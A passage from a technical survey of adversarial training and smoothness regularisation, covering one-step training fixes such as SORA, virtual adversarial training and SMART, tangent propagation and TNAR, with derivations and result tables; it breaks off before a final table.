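They also proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that needs less computation. It replaces every weight by its absolute value and passes the widths of the pixel ranges through the network without its activation functions. The result is an upper limit on how far the outputs can move for any image, and it takes one forward pass to compute. Both methods prevented FGSM training from collapsing at 8/255 and 24/255 on CIFAR-10.

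The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for a seven-layer network that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 |
| Interval bounds alone | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 |

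At the two larger radii, training on interval bounds alone, with no attack, did slightly better than ten-step PGD. But a classifier that gives every image the same label gets 10% on CIFAR-10, so none of these networks is much use at 24/255. The bounds also become very large in deeper networks, and De Palma and colleagues could not train their deeper PreActResNet-18 on them alone.

The advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-100. With the seven-layer network at 24/255, ten-step PGD reached 6.15% and interval bounds reached 3.78%. With the PreActResNet-18, the certified-training losses matched or beat ELLE on CIFAR-10 at radii of 20/255 and above, but ELLE did significantly better on CIFAR-100 at every radius.

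### Adjusting the step instead of the loss

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues presented in 2026, lets the network's nonlinearity determine the length of the FGSM step. Let $g$ be the gradient at the random starting point, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient at the resulting adversarial example. Along $p$, the slope of the loss is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the end. Their ratio,

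$$v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

is 1 if the slope has not changed. If the loss is quadratic and the slope has fallen over a step of length $\alpha$, it reaches zero at a distance of $\alpha/(1-v)$, which is where the loss peaks. SORA replaces $\alpha$ in this formula with a constant, 0.02, and limits the step to twice the radius. At 8/255, the step therefore shrinks once $v$ falls below about 0.68. SORA draws each pixel's step at random between zero and this length.

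Both gradients are already available during training, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. SORA averages $v$ over past batches and applies the result to the next batch. The cosine between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD and FGSM visibly diverged in one FGSM run, so it also serves as a warning.

Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with methods including GradAlign, ELLE, N-FGSM and ten-step PGD, using the same SORA settings throughout. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA almost always used the maximum step, which suggests that the loss was already linear enough. On PathMNIST, a much harder set of medical images, N-FGSM reached 74.86% clean accuracy but only 1.90% under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 84.88% and 35.54%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the robust accuracies were closer, at 15.52% for N-FGSM and 18.56% for SORA.

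The baselines used the best single settings from earlier work, which may not have suited PathMNIST. But Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. ELLE stayed robust on PathMNIST but needed more computation. Removing SORA's adaptive step length cut PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing its random sampling cut it only to 45.35%. The adaptive step length therefore seems to account for most of SORA's robustness.

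### Replacing the loss with an upper bound

The quadratic upper bound of You and Lee can also replace the loss in one-step training. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the attack causes in the vector of logits. The Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits never has an eigenvalue above $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so

$$\ell(x+\delta) \;\le\; \ell(x) + \Delta^\top (\hat p - \hat y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2 ,$$

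where $\hat p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities at $x$ and $\hat y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Training on the right-hand side penalises changes in the logits even when they happen to lower the loss. It needs no double backpropagation.

You and Lee added the bound to existing methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, and the training time with the bound.

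| Method | Original loss (%) | With the bound (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.32 / 43.34 | 71.13 / 38.48 | 1.16 |
| GradAlign | 82.93 / 45.75 | 79.75 / 47.33 | 3.27 |
| ELLE-A | 82.14 / 43.52 | 77.60 / 45.51 | 1.21 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21 / 45.17 | 80.76 / 47.00 | 0.70 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53 / 48.33 | 80.24 / 49.91 | 2.64 |

N-FGSM gained nearly two points of robust accuracy and lost half a point of clean accuracy. With the random start, both accuracies fell. You and Lee suspect that the random start produces adversarial examples too poor for smoothing around them to help.

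### Are linearity penalties still needed?

Smoothness penalties are hard to justify at moderate radii on standard datasets. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over twenty methods with the same networks and settings. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack after 32 minutes of training. GradAlign, which adds a smoothness penalty to one-step training, reached 48.0% after 94 minutes, and PGD training reached 50.5% after 117 minutes. These accuracies are in the usual range for a radius of 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, GradAlign took ten hours, while PGD training, which it was meant to replace, took eight. GradAlign was also less robust than N-FGSM, which took just over two hours.

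ELLE was faster than GradAlign but unstable on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under 50-step PGD, the average was 47.2% and the standard deviation 8.8 points, so much of the failure did not show up in that test. A penalty computed at random points can evidently miss some of the nonlinearity that a strong attack exploits.

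The results on PathMNIST are a reason not to rely on noise on every dataset, even at a perturbation budget of 8/255. SORA is the more attractive remedy on PathMNIST, if others can reproduce its results.

At 16/255 and above, one-step training usually needs more than added noise to avoid collapse, although De Palma and colleagues found some shallow networks in which N-FGSM did not collapse. ELLE is a reasonable choice when multi-step training takes too much compute, particularly on CIFAR-100, and interval bounds are competitive for shallow networks on CIFAR-10. SORA and the quadratic bound might make explicit linearity penalties unnecessary at these radii too, but both were tested mainly at 8/255. Ten-step PGD is still the safer choice at large radii if enough compute is available.

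## How can a classifier be smoothed without labels?

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) needs no labels, because it penalises changes in the network's prediction rather than in its loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) to improve accuracy on new data, which it did well. Its effect on robustness is much less certain, because its developers tested it only against weak attacks.

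### The largest change in the prediction

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the network gives class $k$ at the image $x$. VAT measures the effect of a change $r$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions,

$$D(r) = \sum_k p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+r)},$$

which is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. The penalty is the largest divergence in an L2 ball,

$$R(x) = \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D(r),$$

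averaged over all training images, labelled or not. The network's current prediction takes the place of the correct label, hence "virtual". If that prediction is wrong, the penalty spreads the mistake over the whole ball, so training still needs the ordinary loss on some labelled images.

An attack such as FGSM follows the gradient at $x$, but $D$ has no gradient there. It is never negative and equals zero at $r = 0$, so $r = 0$ is a minimum and the first derivative vanishes. The Hessian $H$ of $D$ therefore decides which direction is worst:

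$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r .$$

In this approximation the maximum is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The worst change has length $\epsilon$ and points along the corresponding eigenvector $u$.

Differentiating $D$ twice at $r = 0$ gives

$$H = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ is again the Jacobian of the logits. This is one of the two parts of the loss Hessian that CURE penalises. The other part, due to curvature of the logits, drops out here because the two predictions are equal at $r = 0$. At small radii, VAT is thus a penalty on steep logits, weighted by how uncertain the network is. It also suits ReLU networks, because it needs no second derivatives of the logits.

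### Finding the worst direction

To find $u$ without computing $H$ in full, VAT uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector $d$ by $H$ and rescales it to unit length. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along $u$ by $\lambda_1$ and the other parts by smaller eigenvalues, so $d$ turns towards $u$. As in CURE, a finite difference over a short step $\xi$ approximates the product:

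$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The gradient at $r = 0$ is zero, so there is nothing to subtract and one backward pass is enough. Miyato and colleagues set $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$ in 2017. A training step with a single power iteration goes as follows.

1. Compute the prediction at $x$ and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random unit vector $d$.
3. Compute the divergence at $x + \xi d$ and backpropagate to the input, which gives a gradient $g$.
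4. Set $r = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.
5. Compute the divergence at $x + r$ and backpropagate to the weights, treating $r$ as a constant.

Steps 3 and 5 each take a forward and a backward pass, as does the ordinary loss. With $K$ power iterations, this makes $K + 2$ backward passes, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD training. VAT needs no double backpropagation because it ignores how $r$ depends on the weights. In the 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues found that this dependence was volatile and that including it made the regularisation ineffective.

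More iterations did not reduce the test error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, which was 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% for one, two and four iterations. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue of $H$ was much larger than the second. Another possible reason is that, by its formula, $H$ has rank at most nine when there are ten classes, so a single multiplication removes everything in $d$ outside a nine-dimensional subspace.

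### Why a confident network pays little

The two-class logistic model shows how the penalty depends on confidence. Let the score be $s = w \cdot x + b$ and let $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ be the probability of the first class. A change $r$ moves the score by $w \cdot r$, which is at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ in size, and so

$$R \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \epsilon^2 \|w\|_2^2 .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so with the same weights, the penalty is about 25 times smaller for the confident prediction.

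A network can even lower its penalty by becoming steeper. At a score of 5, doubling $w$ and $b$ quadruples $\|w\|_2^2$ but divides $p(1-p)$ by about 146, so the penalty falls by a factor of about 37. The doubling doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example remains.

Confidence offers less protection when the ball reaches across the decision boundary. VAT uses the quadratic approximation only to choose a direction, then computes the actual divergence at the full distance. If the perturbation $r$ lowers the score from 5 to −4, the approximation gives 0.27 but the actual divergence is 3.95. The approximation is the same for $-r$, which raises the score to 14 and gives an actual divergence of only 0.05. The random start decides which sign VAT uses, so here it would try the direction that crosses the boundary in only about half of its steps.

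### Adding an entropy term

For their hardest image datasets, Miyato and colleagues also penalised the entropy of the predictions, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when the network is confident. In the two-class model, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the entropy from 0.69 to 0.06 and also reduces the VAT penalty. The VAT penalty therefore does not counteract the entropy penalty far from the boundary.

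The two terms conflict close to the boundary, because confident predictions there require steep logits, which VAT penalises most heavily where predictions are uncertain. Training can lower both terms by moving the boundary to a region with few images. If the classes form separate clusters, the boundary should be there. In a demonstration with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in the plane, the boundary cut through the clusters early in training. The penalty was high there, and VAT then pushed the boundary out.

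The entropy term is a risk for robustness because it rewards high confidence, which can cause gradient masking. A measured gain in robustness would need checking with attacks that don't depend on the gradient of the loss.

Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, treats VAT as a special case of penalising a network's Lipschitz constant. In a replication on CIFAR-10, Terjék found the entropy term important, and replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between logits. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance does not shrink when the network is confident. Test accuracy rose from 82.46% to 83.54%, but Terjék also drew the radius at random instead of fixing it, so the new distance may not account for the whole gain.

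### Is the worst direction better than a random one?

Without the power iteration, VAT becomes training on random perturbations. The average penalty is then proportional to the mean eigenvalue of $H$ instead of the largest. On a CIFAR-10 image, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are positive, so to second order the average random penalty is at least 341 times smaller than the adversarial penalty at the same radius.

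A larger radius can make up for some of this, and Miyato and colleagues tuned the radius for each method. VAT still did better than random perturbations on every dataset. With all the labels, the test error on MNIST was 1.11% without either method, 0.84% with random perturbations and 0.64% with VAT. Adversarial training under an L2 limit reached 0.71%. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.67% without perturbations, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT.

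Random directions also make the training gradient noisier, by up to a factor of three on MNIST. To test whether this noise explained the gap, Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update and retuned the penalty weight. VAT still performed better, so smoothing the classifier in its most sensitive direction seems to help beyond reducing gradient noise.

### Learning from a few labels

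The largest gains came when most images had no label. The table gives the test error in percent for classifiers trained without shifted or mirrored copies of the images.

| Training | Network | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Small | 8.41 | 18.56 |
| VAT | Small | 6.83 | 14.87 |
| VAT | Large | 5.77 | 14.18 |
| VAT with entropy term | Large | 4.28 | 13.15 |

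The best earlier error rates in the comparison were 5.43% and 16.55%. Adding slightly shifted copies of the images, and mirrored ones on CIFAR-10, brought VAT with the entropy term down to 3.86% and 10.55%. These were records in 2017, but later semi-supervised methods have beaten them. For comparison, the large network had an error rate of 6.67% when it trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels without VAT.

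Suzuki and Sato (2020) point out in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* that if VAT's ball is small, two images of the same class more than $2\epsilon$ apart need not receive the same label, but if it is large, it can extend into another class. They replaced VAT's added noise with the worst choice among changes that should preserve the label, such as small distortions and colour shifts, and obtained lower errors. Yu and colleagues instead treat directions along and across the data manifold separately.

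Suzuki and Sato also note that VAT's perturbation always has the full length $\epsilon$, so the penalty compares the image only with points on the surface of the ball. They increased the radius gradually during training so that the penalty would smooth the classifier inside the ball too.

### Did VAT make networks robust?

Miyato and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without VAT, used each to make virtual adversarial examples, and tested both networks on them. With perturbations of L2 norm around 1, which visibly damaged the images but left them recognisable, the VAT network made far fewer mistakes. It was also robust to the examples made against it. At much larger norms, its predictions changed more often than the ordinary network's, which Miyato and colleagues consider more natural because little of the original image was left.

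This is weak evidence of robustness. The perturbations came from the method the network had trained against, and the experiment included neither PGD nor any gradient-free attack. Both the sign problem and the confidence problem make a one-iteration attack easy to withstand. Miyato and colleagues also whitened the CIFAR-10 images (a rescaling that removes correlations between pixels), so their perturbation lengths may not match the usual radii.

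The radius in virtual adversarial training was chosen for clean accuracy, and the best one on CIFAR-10 produced images on the verge of total corruption. A radius that suits learning from few labels may not suit a defence against imperceptible changes. TRADES, a similar method designed for robustness, searches for the perturbation in several steps.

### Perturbing words

VAT cannot add a small perturbation to a word directly, because words are discrete. A language network first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding, and Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied VAT to these vectors. They normalised the embeddings because the network could otherwise make any fixed perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings. They state that the method is not a defence, because a perturbed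 embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings.

As a regulariser, VAT reduced the test error from 7.39% to 5.91% on IMDB, a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training examples. Random perturbations on the same data reduced it only to 6.78%. VAT also improved the word embeddings. "Bad" had been the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words occur in similar sentences, and VAT moved it to 21st place.

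On the short reviews of the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, VAT alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Training used fewer than 10,000 labelled examples and almost eight million unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty outweighed the ordinary loss, so that training favoured stable answers over correct ones. Combining VAT with adversarial training on the labelled examples reduced the error to 16.6%.

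*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applies the penalty when fine-tuning large pretrained language models. It adds up the KL divergence in both directions, changes each embedding coordinate by at most $10^{-5}$, and takes one search step per update. A second term discourages the predictions from changing much between updates. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained model, on MNLI and RTE, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE only 2,500.

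| Fine-tuning | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| Smoothness term only | 85.4 | 71.2 |
| Update term only | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 |

On MNLI, the smoothness term accounts for most of the gain. On RTE, either term alone produces nearly all of it, which suggests that limiting fine-tuning in some way mattered more on this small dataset than smoothness in particular.

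Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a collection of adversarial questions of the same type. With training on ANLI alone, SMART raised the test accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, from 51.9% to 56.9%. But ANLI is a fixed set of hard questions, so it does not measure whether an attacker could change the model's answer to a given question by altering a few words.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

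Researchers still use VAT on language models, mostly as a point of comparison. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) includes among its baseline defences a version that perturbs individual tokens (words or pieces of words). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists VAT as a training option that usually takes less computation than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks.

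In the most direct recent test, SMART did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to answer questions about a passage, using 200 examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Ordinary fine-tuning answered 58.92% of clean questions exactly right, and SMART 52.64%. With swapped words in the input, the figures were 32.44% and 28.44%. SMART also did worse with Llama-2-7B on questions about tweets. Two hundred examples are very few, and SMART might have done better with other settings, but these results are a strong reason not to assume that its gains on BERT carry over.

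Part of the difficulty may be that a small ball around the original embeddings is the wrong shape to cover text edits. Cohen and colleagues found that deleting a letter often splits a word into different tokens, which moves the embeddings far outside any such ball. In a test of word relations with deleted letters, label-based training on embedding perturbations raised accuracy only from 60.67% to 60.84%. Accuracy rose to 65.14% when they also trained on the single-character edits estimated from the gradient to be most harmful. For question answering, their best results came from having another language model write variants of each example and training on the variant with the highest loss.

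Researchers also perturb embeddings to defend language models against harmful prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on continuous adversarial training, which uses gradients to find harmful changes to the embeddings. Its objective gives more weight to the examples with the highest adversarial loss, whereas VAT's would penalise any change in the prediction, harmful or not.

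## What changes when directions along and across the data manifold are treated separately?

VAT searches a ball in which every direction counts the same. Yu and colleagues' tangent-normal adversarial regularisation (TNAR) replaces this with two searches, one along the data manifold and one across it, each with its own radius. TNAR made fewer mistakes than VAT when only a few training images had labels. Yu and colleagues did not test the resulting classifiers against adversarial attacks, so their experiments don't show how TNAR affects robustness.

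### Directions chosen by hand

Smoothing a classifier in selected directions is an older idea than VAT. As a picture of a handwritten 3 is slowly rotated, it traces a curve in the space of all images. The curve's direction at the original picture is a tangent direction. Shifting or stretching the digit gives other tangent directions, and none of these small changes should alter the label.

Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, calculated such directions from the images themselves. To get the tangent vector for rotation, they rotated a slightly blurred image by a tiny angle, subtracted the original and divided by the angle. With one such vector $t_i$ for each kind of change, their penalty is

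$$R(x) = \sum_i \|J\,t_i\|_2^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network's outputs. Double backpropagation penalises slopes in all directions, whereas tangent propagation leaves the network free to be steep in every direction that nobody has listed. It also covers combinations of the listed changes. If the output does not react to small horizontal or vertical shifts, it does not react to small diagonal ones either, because the derivative in a combined direction is the same combination of the separate derivatives.

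An alternative to tangent propagation is to add rotated and shifted copies to the training set. Simard and colleagues objected that the copies are so similar to the originals that a network learns little from each. They compared the two approaches on a toy problem, a function of one input with three flat stretches. Tangent propagation settled after 1,300 passes through its training data, while training on the enlarged set took 8,000. Each pass was also shorter with tangent propagation, so it was about ten times as fast overall.

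### Learning the directions from data

Rotations and shifts are easy to list for digits, but nobody can list all the ways a photograph of a dog can change and still show a dog. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011) instead learned the directions of such changes from unlabelled data. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns an image into a code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. They also penalised the encoder's Jacobian so that the code would change as little as possible when the image changed.

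The penalty reduces the code's sensitivity to every change in the image, but the decoder can reconstruct similar training images accurately only if their codes differ. The encoder therefore ends up sensitive to only a few directions at each image, which Rifai and colleagues took as the tangent directions. On MNIST, these mostly looked like small shifts and rotations, even though nobody had specified those transformations in advance.

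Using these directions in the tangent propagation penalty reduced the test error on MNIST from 13.47% to 12.03% with 100 labels, from 4.77% to 3.64% with 1,000, and from 1.04% to 0.81% with all the labels. The comparison network had the same pretraining but no tangent penalty, so the gain comes from the penalty and not just from the unlabelled images.

*On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the same idea as a form of data augmentation, in which a small random step along the learned tangents produces a new training image. In *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017), Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher had already taken the tangents from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to turn random codes into realistic images. Their method is the closest forerunner of TNAR because it combines tangent propagation with a penalty on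 the classifier's sensitivity to small input changes in any direction.

### Two kinds of smoothness

Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, had already given the two kinds of smoothness separate weights. They worked with kernel methods such as support vector machines, not neural networks. For a classifier $f$ and $l$ labelled examples, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} V(x_i, y_i, f) \;+\; \gamma_A \|f\|_K^2 \;+\; \gamma_I \int_{\mathcal M} \|\nabla_{\mathcal M} f\|^2 \, dP(x).$$

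$V$ is the loss. The term with $\gamma_A$ penalises functions that vary quickly anywhere in the input space, and the term with $\gamma_I$ penalises only variation along the manifold $\mathcal M$.

Nobody knows the manifold exactly, so Belkin and colleagues estimate the integral from pairs of data points. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i) - f(x_j)\big)^2 ,$$

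where the weight $W_{ij}$ is large for points that are close together. The sum does not involve labels, so unlabelled points count in full. A chain of unlabelled points can therefore carry a label from one end of a curved cluster to the other.

Belkin and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping the general penalty as well. A finite sample does not determine how $f$ should behave away from the sampled points, and the data may not lie near a manifold. Both reasons also apply to TNAR's normal term.

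Whether knowing the manifold helps depends on the problem. Niyogi (2013), in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, described a class of problems that no learner can solve effectively from labelled examples alone. A learner that knows the manifold, or estimates it from unlabelled examples, can solve them with relatively few labels. The benefit can therefore be large, but photographs may not belong to that class.

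### From one ball to two searches

Yu and colleagues base TNAR on three assumptions.

1. Images lie near a low-dimensional data manifold.
2. Each observed image is a point on the manifold plus noise that does not depend on that point.
3. Two points that are close along the manifold have similar class probabilities.

A good classifier should then change slowly along the manifold and ignore the noise that pushes images off it. TNAR encourages each property with a separate penalty. The tangent term is the largest divergence between the predictions before and after a change $r_\parallel$ of length at most $\epsilon_1$ within the tangent space. The normal term is defined the same way for a change $r_\perp$ of length at most $\epsilon_2$ perpendicular to the tangent space. Yu and colleagues add both terms and VAT's entropy term to the ordinary loss. They give all the terms a weight of 1 and tune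 $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ instead.

A case with two dimensions shows what this changes. Let $t$ be the distance moved along the manifold and $n$ the distance moved across it, and suppose that the divergence is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 \cdot t^2 + 9 \cdot n^2\big).$$

The curvature is 1 along the manifold and 9 across it. VAT with a radius of 1 moves straight across the manifold, where the divergence is $\tfrac12 \cdot 9 \cdot 1^2 = 4.5$. TNAR with a tangent radius of 3 and a normal radius of 1 has a tangent term of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 3^2 = 4.5$ and a normal term of 4.5, which sum to 9.

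| | VAT penalty | TNAR penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original curvatures | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Curvature along the manifold doubled | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Curvature across the manifold doubled | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The first doubling does not change VAT's penalty, because VAT measures only the worst direction. A larger radius would not help, since the worst direction would still be the one across the manifold. VAT starts to smooth the classifier along the manifold only after training has reduced the curvature across it to the same level as the curvature along it. TNAR smooths the classifier in both directions from the start, and the ratio of the radii determines how much each direction counts. In this quadratic case, tripling a radius has the same effect as multiplying that term's weight by nine.

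### Are images of different classes too close for VAT?

Yu and colleagues also argue that VAT's ball is the wrong shape for photographs. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the Euclidean distance to the nearest image of the same class and to the nearest image of any other class. For most, the image from another class was closer or about equally close. Among each image's 100 nearest neighbours, other classes outnumbered its own. They conclude that a classifier has to change its answer within such a neighbourhood, so VAT should not force it to stay constant there.

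The measurement is weaker evidence for this than it seems. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about 90% of an image's neighbours would belong to other classes even if pixel distance had nothing to do with class. There are also about nine times as many images in the other classes as in the image's own, which makes it more likely that one of them is close.

The distances in Yu and colleagues' plot run from about 1,000 to 3,500. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart when pixel values go from 0 to 1, so the plot must use values from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the distances are about 4 to 14. Balls around two images that are 4 apart do not overlap unless their radius exceeds 2, so a VAT penalty with a radius of 1, which Yu and colleagues chose for their normal term, would not directly force two such images to share a label. The argument is stronger at a radius of 5, which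 they chose for the tangent term.

### Getting the tangent space from a generative model

TNAR needs the tangent directions at every training image. Yu and colleagues get them from a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained so that its codes follow a simple probability distribution. Let $z$ be the code of an image and $\text{Dec}$ the decoder. A small change $\eta$ to the code changes the decoded image by

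$$\text{Dec}(z + \eta) - \text{Dec}(z) \approx T\eta ,$$

where $T$ is the decoder's Jacobian at $z$. Its columns span the tangent space. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 the code has 512 coordinates, so $T$ has 3,072 rows and 512 columns. Yu and colleagues train the VAE first, on images without labels, and leave it unchanged while they train the classifier.

Their other source of tangents is a localized GAN. Its generator takes an image $x$ and a code, and learns to return $x$ when the code is zero, so it needs no encoder. A further penalty during training pushes the columns of $T$ to be mutually perpendicular and of unit length.

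### Finding the worst tangent direction

As in VAT, the divergence close to an image is $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its Hessian. Restricting the change to the tangent space means setting $r = T\eta$, so the task is to

$$\text{maximise } \tfrac12\,\eta^\top T^\top H T\,\eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^\top T^\top T\,\eta \le \epsilon_1^2 .$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, $T^\top H T\,\eta = \mu\, T^\top T\,\eta$, and the solution with the largest $\mu$ gives the worst direction. $T^\top T$ replaces the identity matrix of an ordinary eigenvalue problem because the limit applies to the change in the image, not the change in the code.

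Suppose changing one code coordinate moves the image ten times as far as changing another by the same amount, and the classifier is equally sensitive to both directions per unit of image change. A search that limits the size of the code change would weight the first coordinate 100 times as heavily as the second, only because it moves the image further. Dividing by $T^\top T$ removes this difference.

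VAT's power iteration needs one extra step here. Starting from a random $\eta$, each round goes as follows.

1. Compute $v = T^\top H T\,\eta$.
2. Solve $T^\top T\, w = v$ for $w$.
3. Rescale $w$ to unit length and use it as the new $\eta$.

Neither matrix has to be stored in memory. $T^\top H T$ is the Hessian of the divergence with respect to the code, because the chain rule's extra term for the decoder's curvature contains the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero here, as in VAT. Software can therefore find $v$ by differentiating the divergence with respect to $\eta$, taking the inner product with the current $\eta$, and differentiating again.

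The second step uses conjugate gradients, a method that solves linear equations using only products of the matrix with vectors. Differentiating $\|\text{Dec}(z+\eta) - \text{Dec}(z)\|_2^2$ twice in the same way gives these products for $2T^\top T$ instead of $T^\top T$, but rescaling the result removes the factor of two. If a localized GAN met its training target perfectly, $T^\top T$ would be the identity and this step would be unnecessary.

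The final perturbation is $r_\parallel = \epsilon_1 T\eta / \|T\eta\|_2$. TNAR adds it to the real image, computes the actual divergence there and trains the classifier to reduce it.

Yu and colleagues say that their method adds a constant number of passes to VAT, regardless of image size. But each conjugate-gradient step takes two backward passes through the decoder, and they don't report training times.

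### Finding the worst normal direction

A truly normal perturbation would be perpendicular to all 512 tangent directions, which means that $T^\top r = 0$. Yu and colleagues considered this too hard to compute. They ask only that $r$ be perpendicular to the one tangent perturbation they have already found, and they enforce this with a penalty:

$$\text{maximise } \tfrac12\, r^\top H r - \lambda\,(r_\parallel^\top r)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_2 \le \epsilon_2 .$$

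The result can still lie partly, even mostly, in the other 511 tangent directions, so "normal" is a loose name for it. The full condition may also have been feasible to enforce, since one backward pass through the decoder gives $T^\top r$, and removing the whole tangent part of $r$ would then require solving the equations in step 2 above once more.

The formula that Yu and colleagues print for the power iteration is wrong in both versions of their paper. It subtracts $\lambda\,(r_\parallel^\top r_\parallel)\,r$, which is only a multiple of $r$ and so does nothing to turn $r$ away from $r_\parallel$. The correct step is

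$$r \leftarrow \tfrac12 H r - \lambda\,(r_\parallel^\top r)\,r_\parallel + \lambda\,\|r_\parallel\|_2^2\, r ,$$

followed by rescaling to length $\epsilon_2$. The middle term subtracts a multiple of $r_\parallel$ in proportion to how far $r$ points along it. The last term keeps all the eigenvalues from becoming negative, since power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest size, whatever its sign. The printed formula has $\|r_\parallel\|_2$ here instead of its square. At a tangent radius of 5 that gives 5 where the guarantee needs 25. The mistakes may be confined to the printed formula and absent from the code.

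Even the corrected step enforces orthogonality only weakly at the values Yu and colleagues chose. On CIFAR-10 they set $\lambda = 0.001$, with radii of 5 and 1, so the penalty for a "normal" perturbation pointing exactly along $r_\parallel$ would lower the objective by $0.001 \times (5 \times 1)^2 = 0.025$. On SVHN, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and radii of 0.2 and 2, it would lower the objective by 0.0016. The search would therefore return the tangent direction again whenever it was even slightly more damaging than the alternatives, and on SVHN the normal term is close to ordinary VAT.

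Subtracting the component along $r_\parallel$ after every multiplication by $H$ would be simpler. It would make $r$ exactly perpendicular to $r_\parallel$ and need neither $\lambda$ nor the last term.

### The two-rings test

Yu and colleagues first tried TNAR on points scattered around two concentric circles with radii of 0.9 and 1.1. Each circle was a class with three labelled points, and there were 3,000 unlabelled points in total.

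Training on the labelled points alone gave an error of 32.95%, and VAT reduced it to 23.80%. TNAR's error was 12.45% with an autoencoder's rough estimate of the circles and 9.90% with the true circles. With the true circles, adding the entropy term reduced the error to zero. The stated noise variance of 0.25 must be a misprint or a similar error, because noise that large would blur together two circles only 0.2 apart.

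The split helps because TNAR can compare points about four times as far apart along the tangent without crossing into the other class. A ball around a point on the inner circle reaches the midpoint between the circles at a radius of 0.1. A step along the tangent also leaves the circle, because the circle curves away, but it reaches the midpoint only after a distance of $\sqrt{1.0^2 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$.

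### Results with few labels

The next table gives test errors in percent on real images. All the methods use the same large network and the entropy term, and none uses shifted or mirrored copies of the images. The VAT figures come from Miyato and colleagues.

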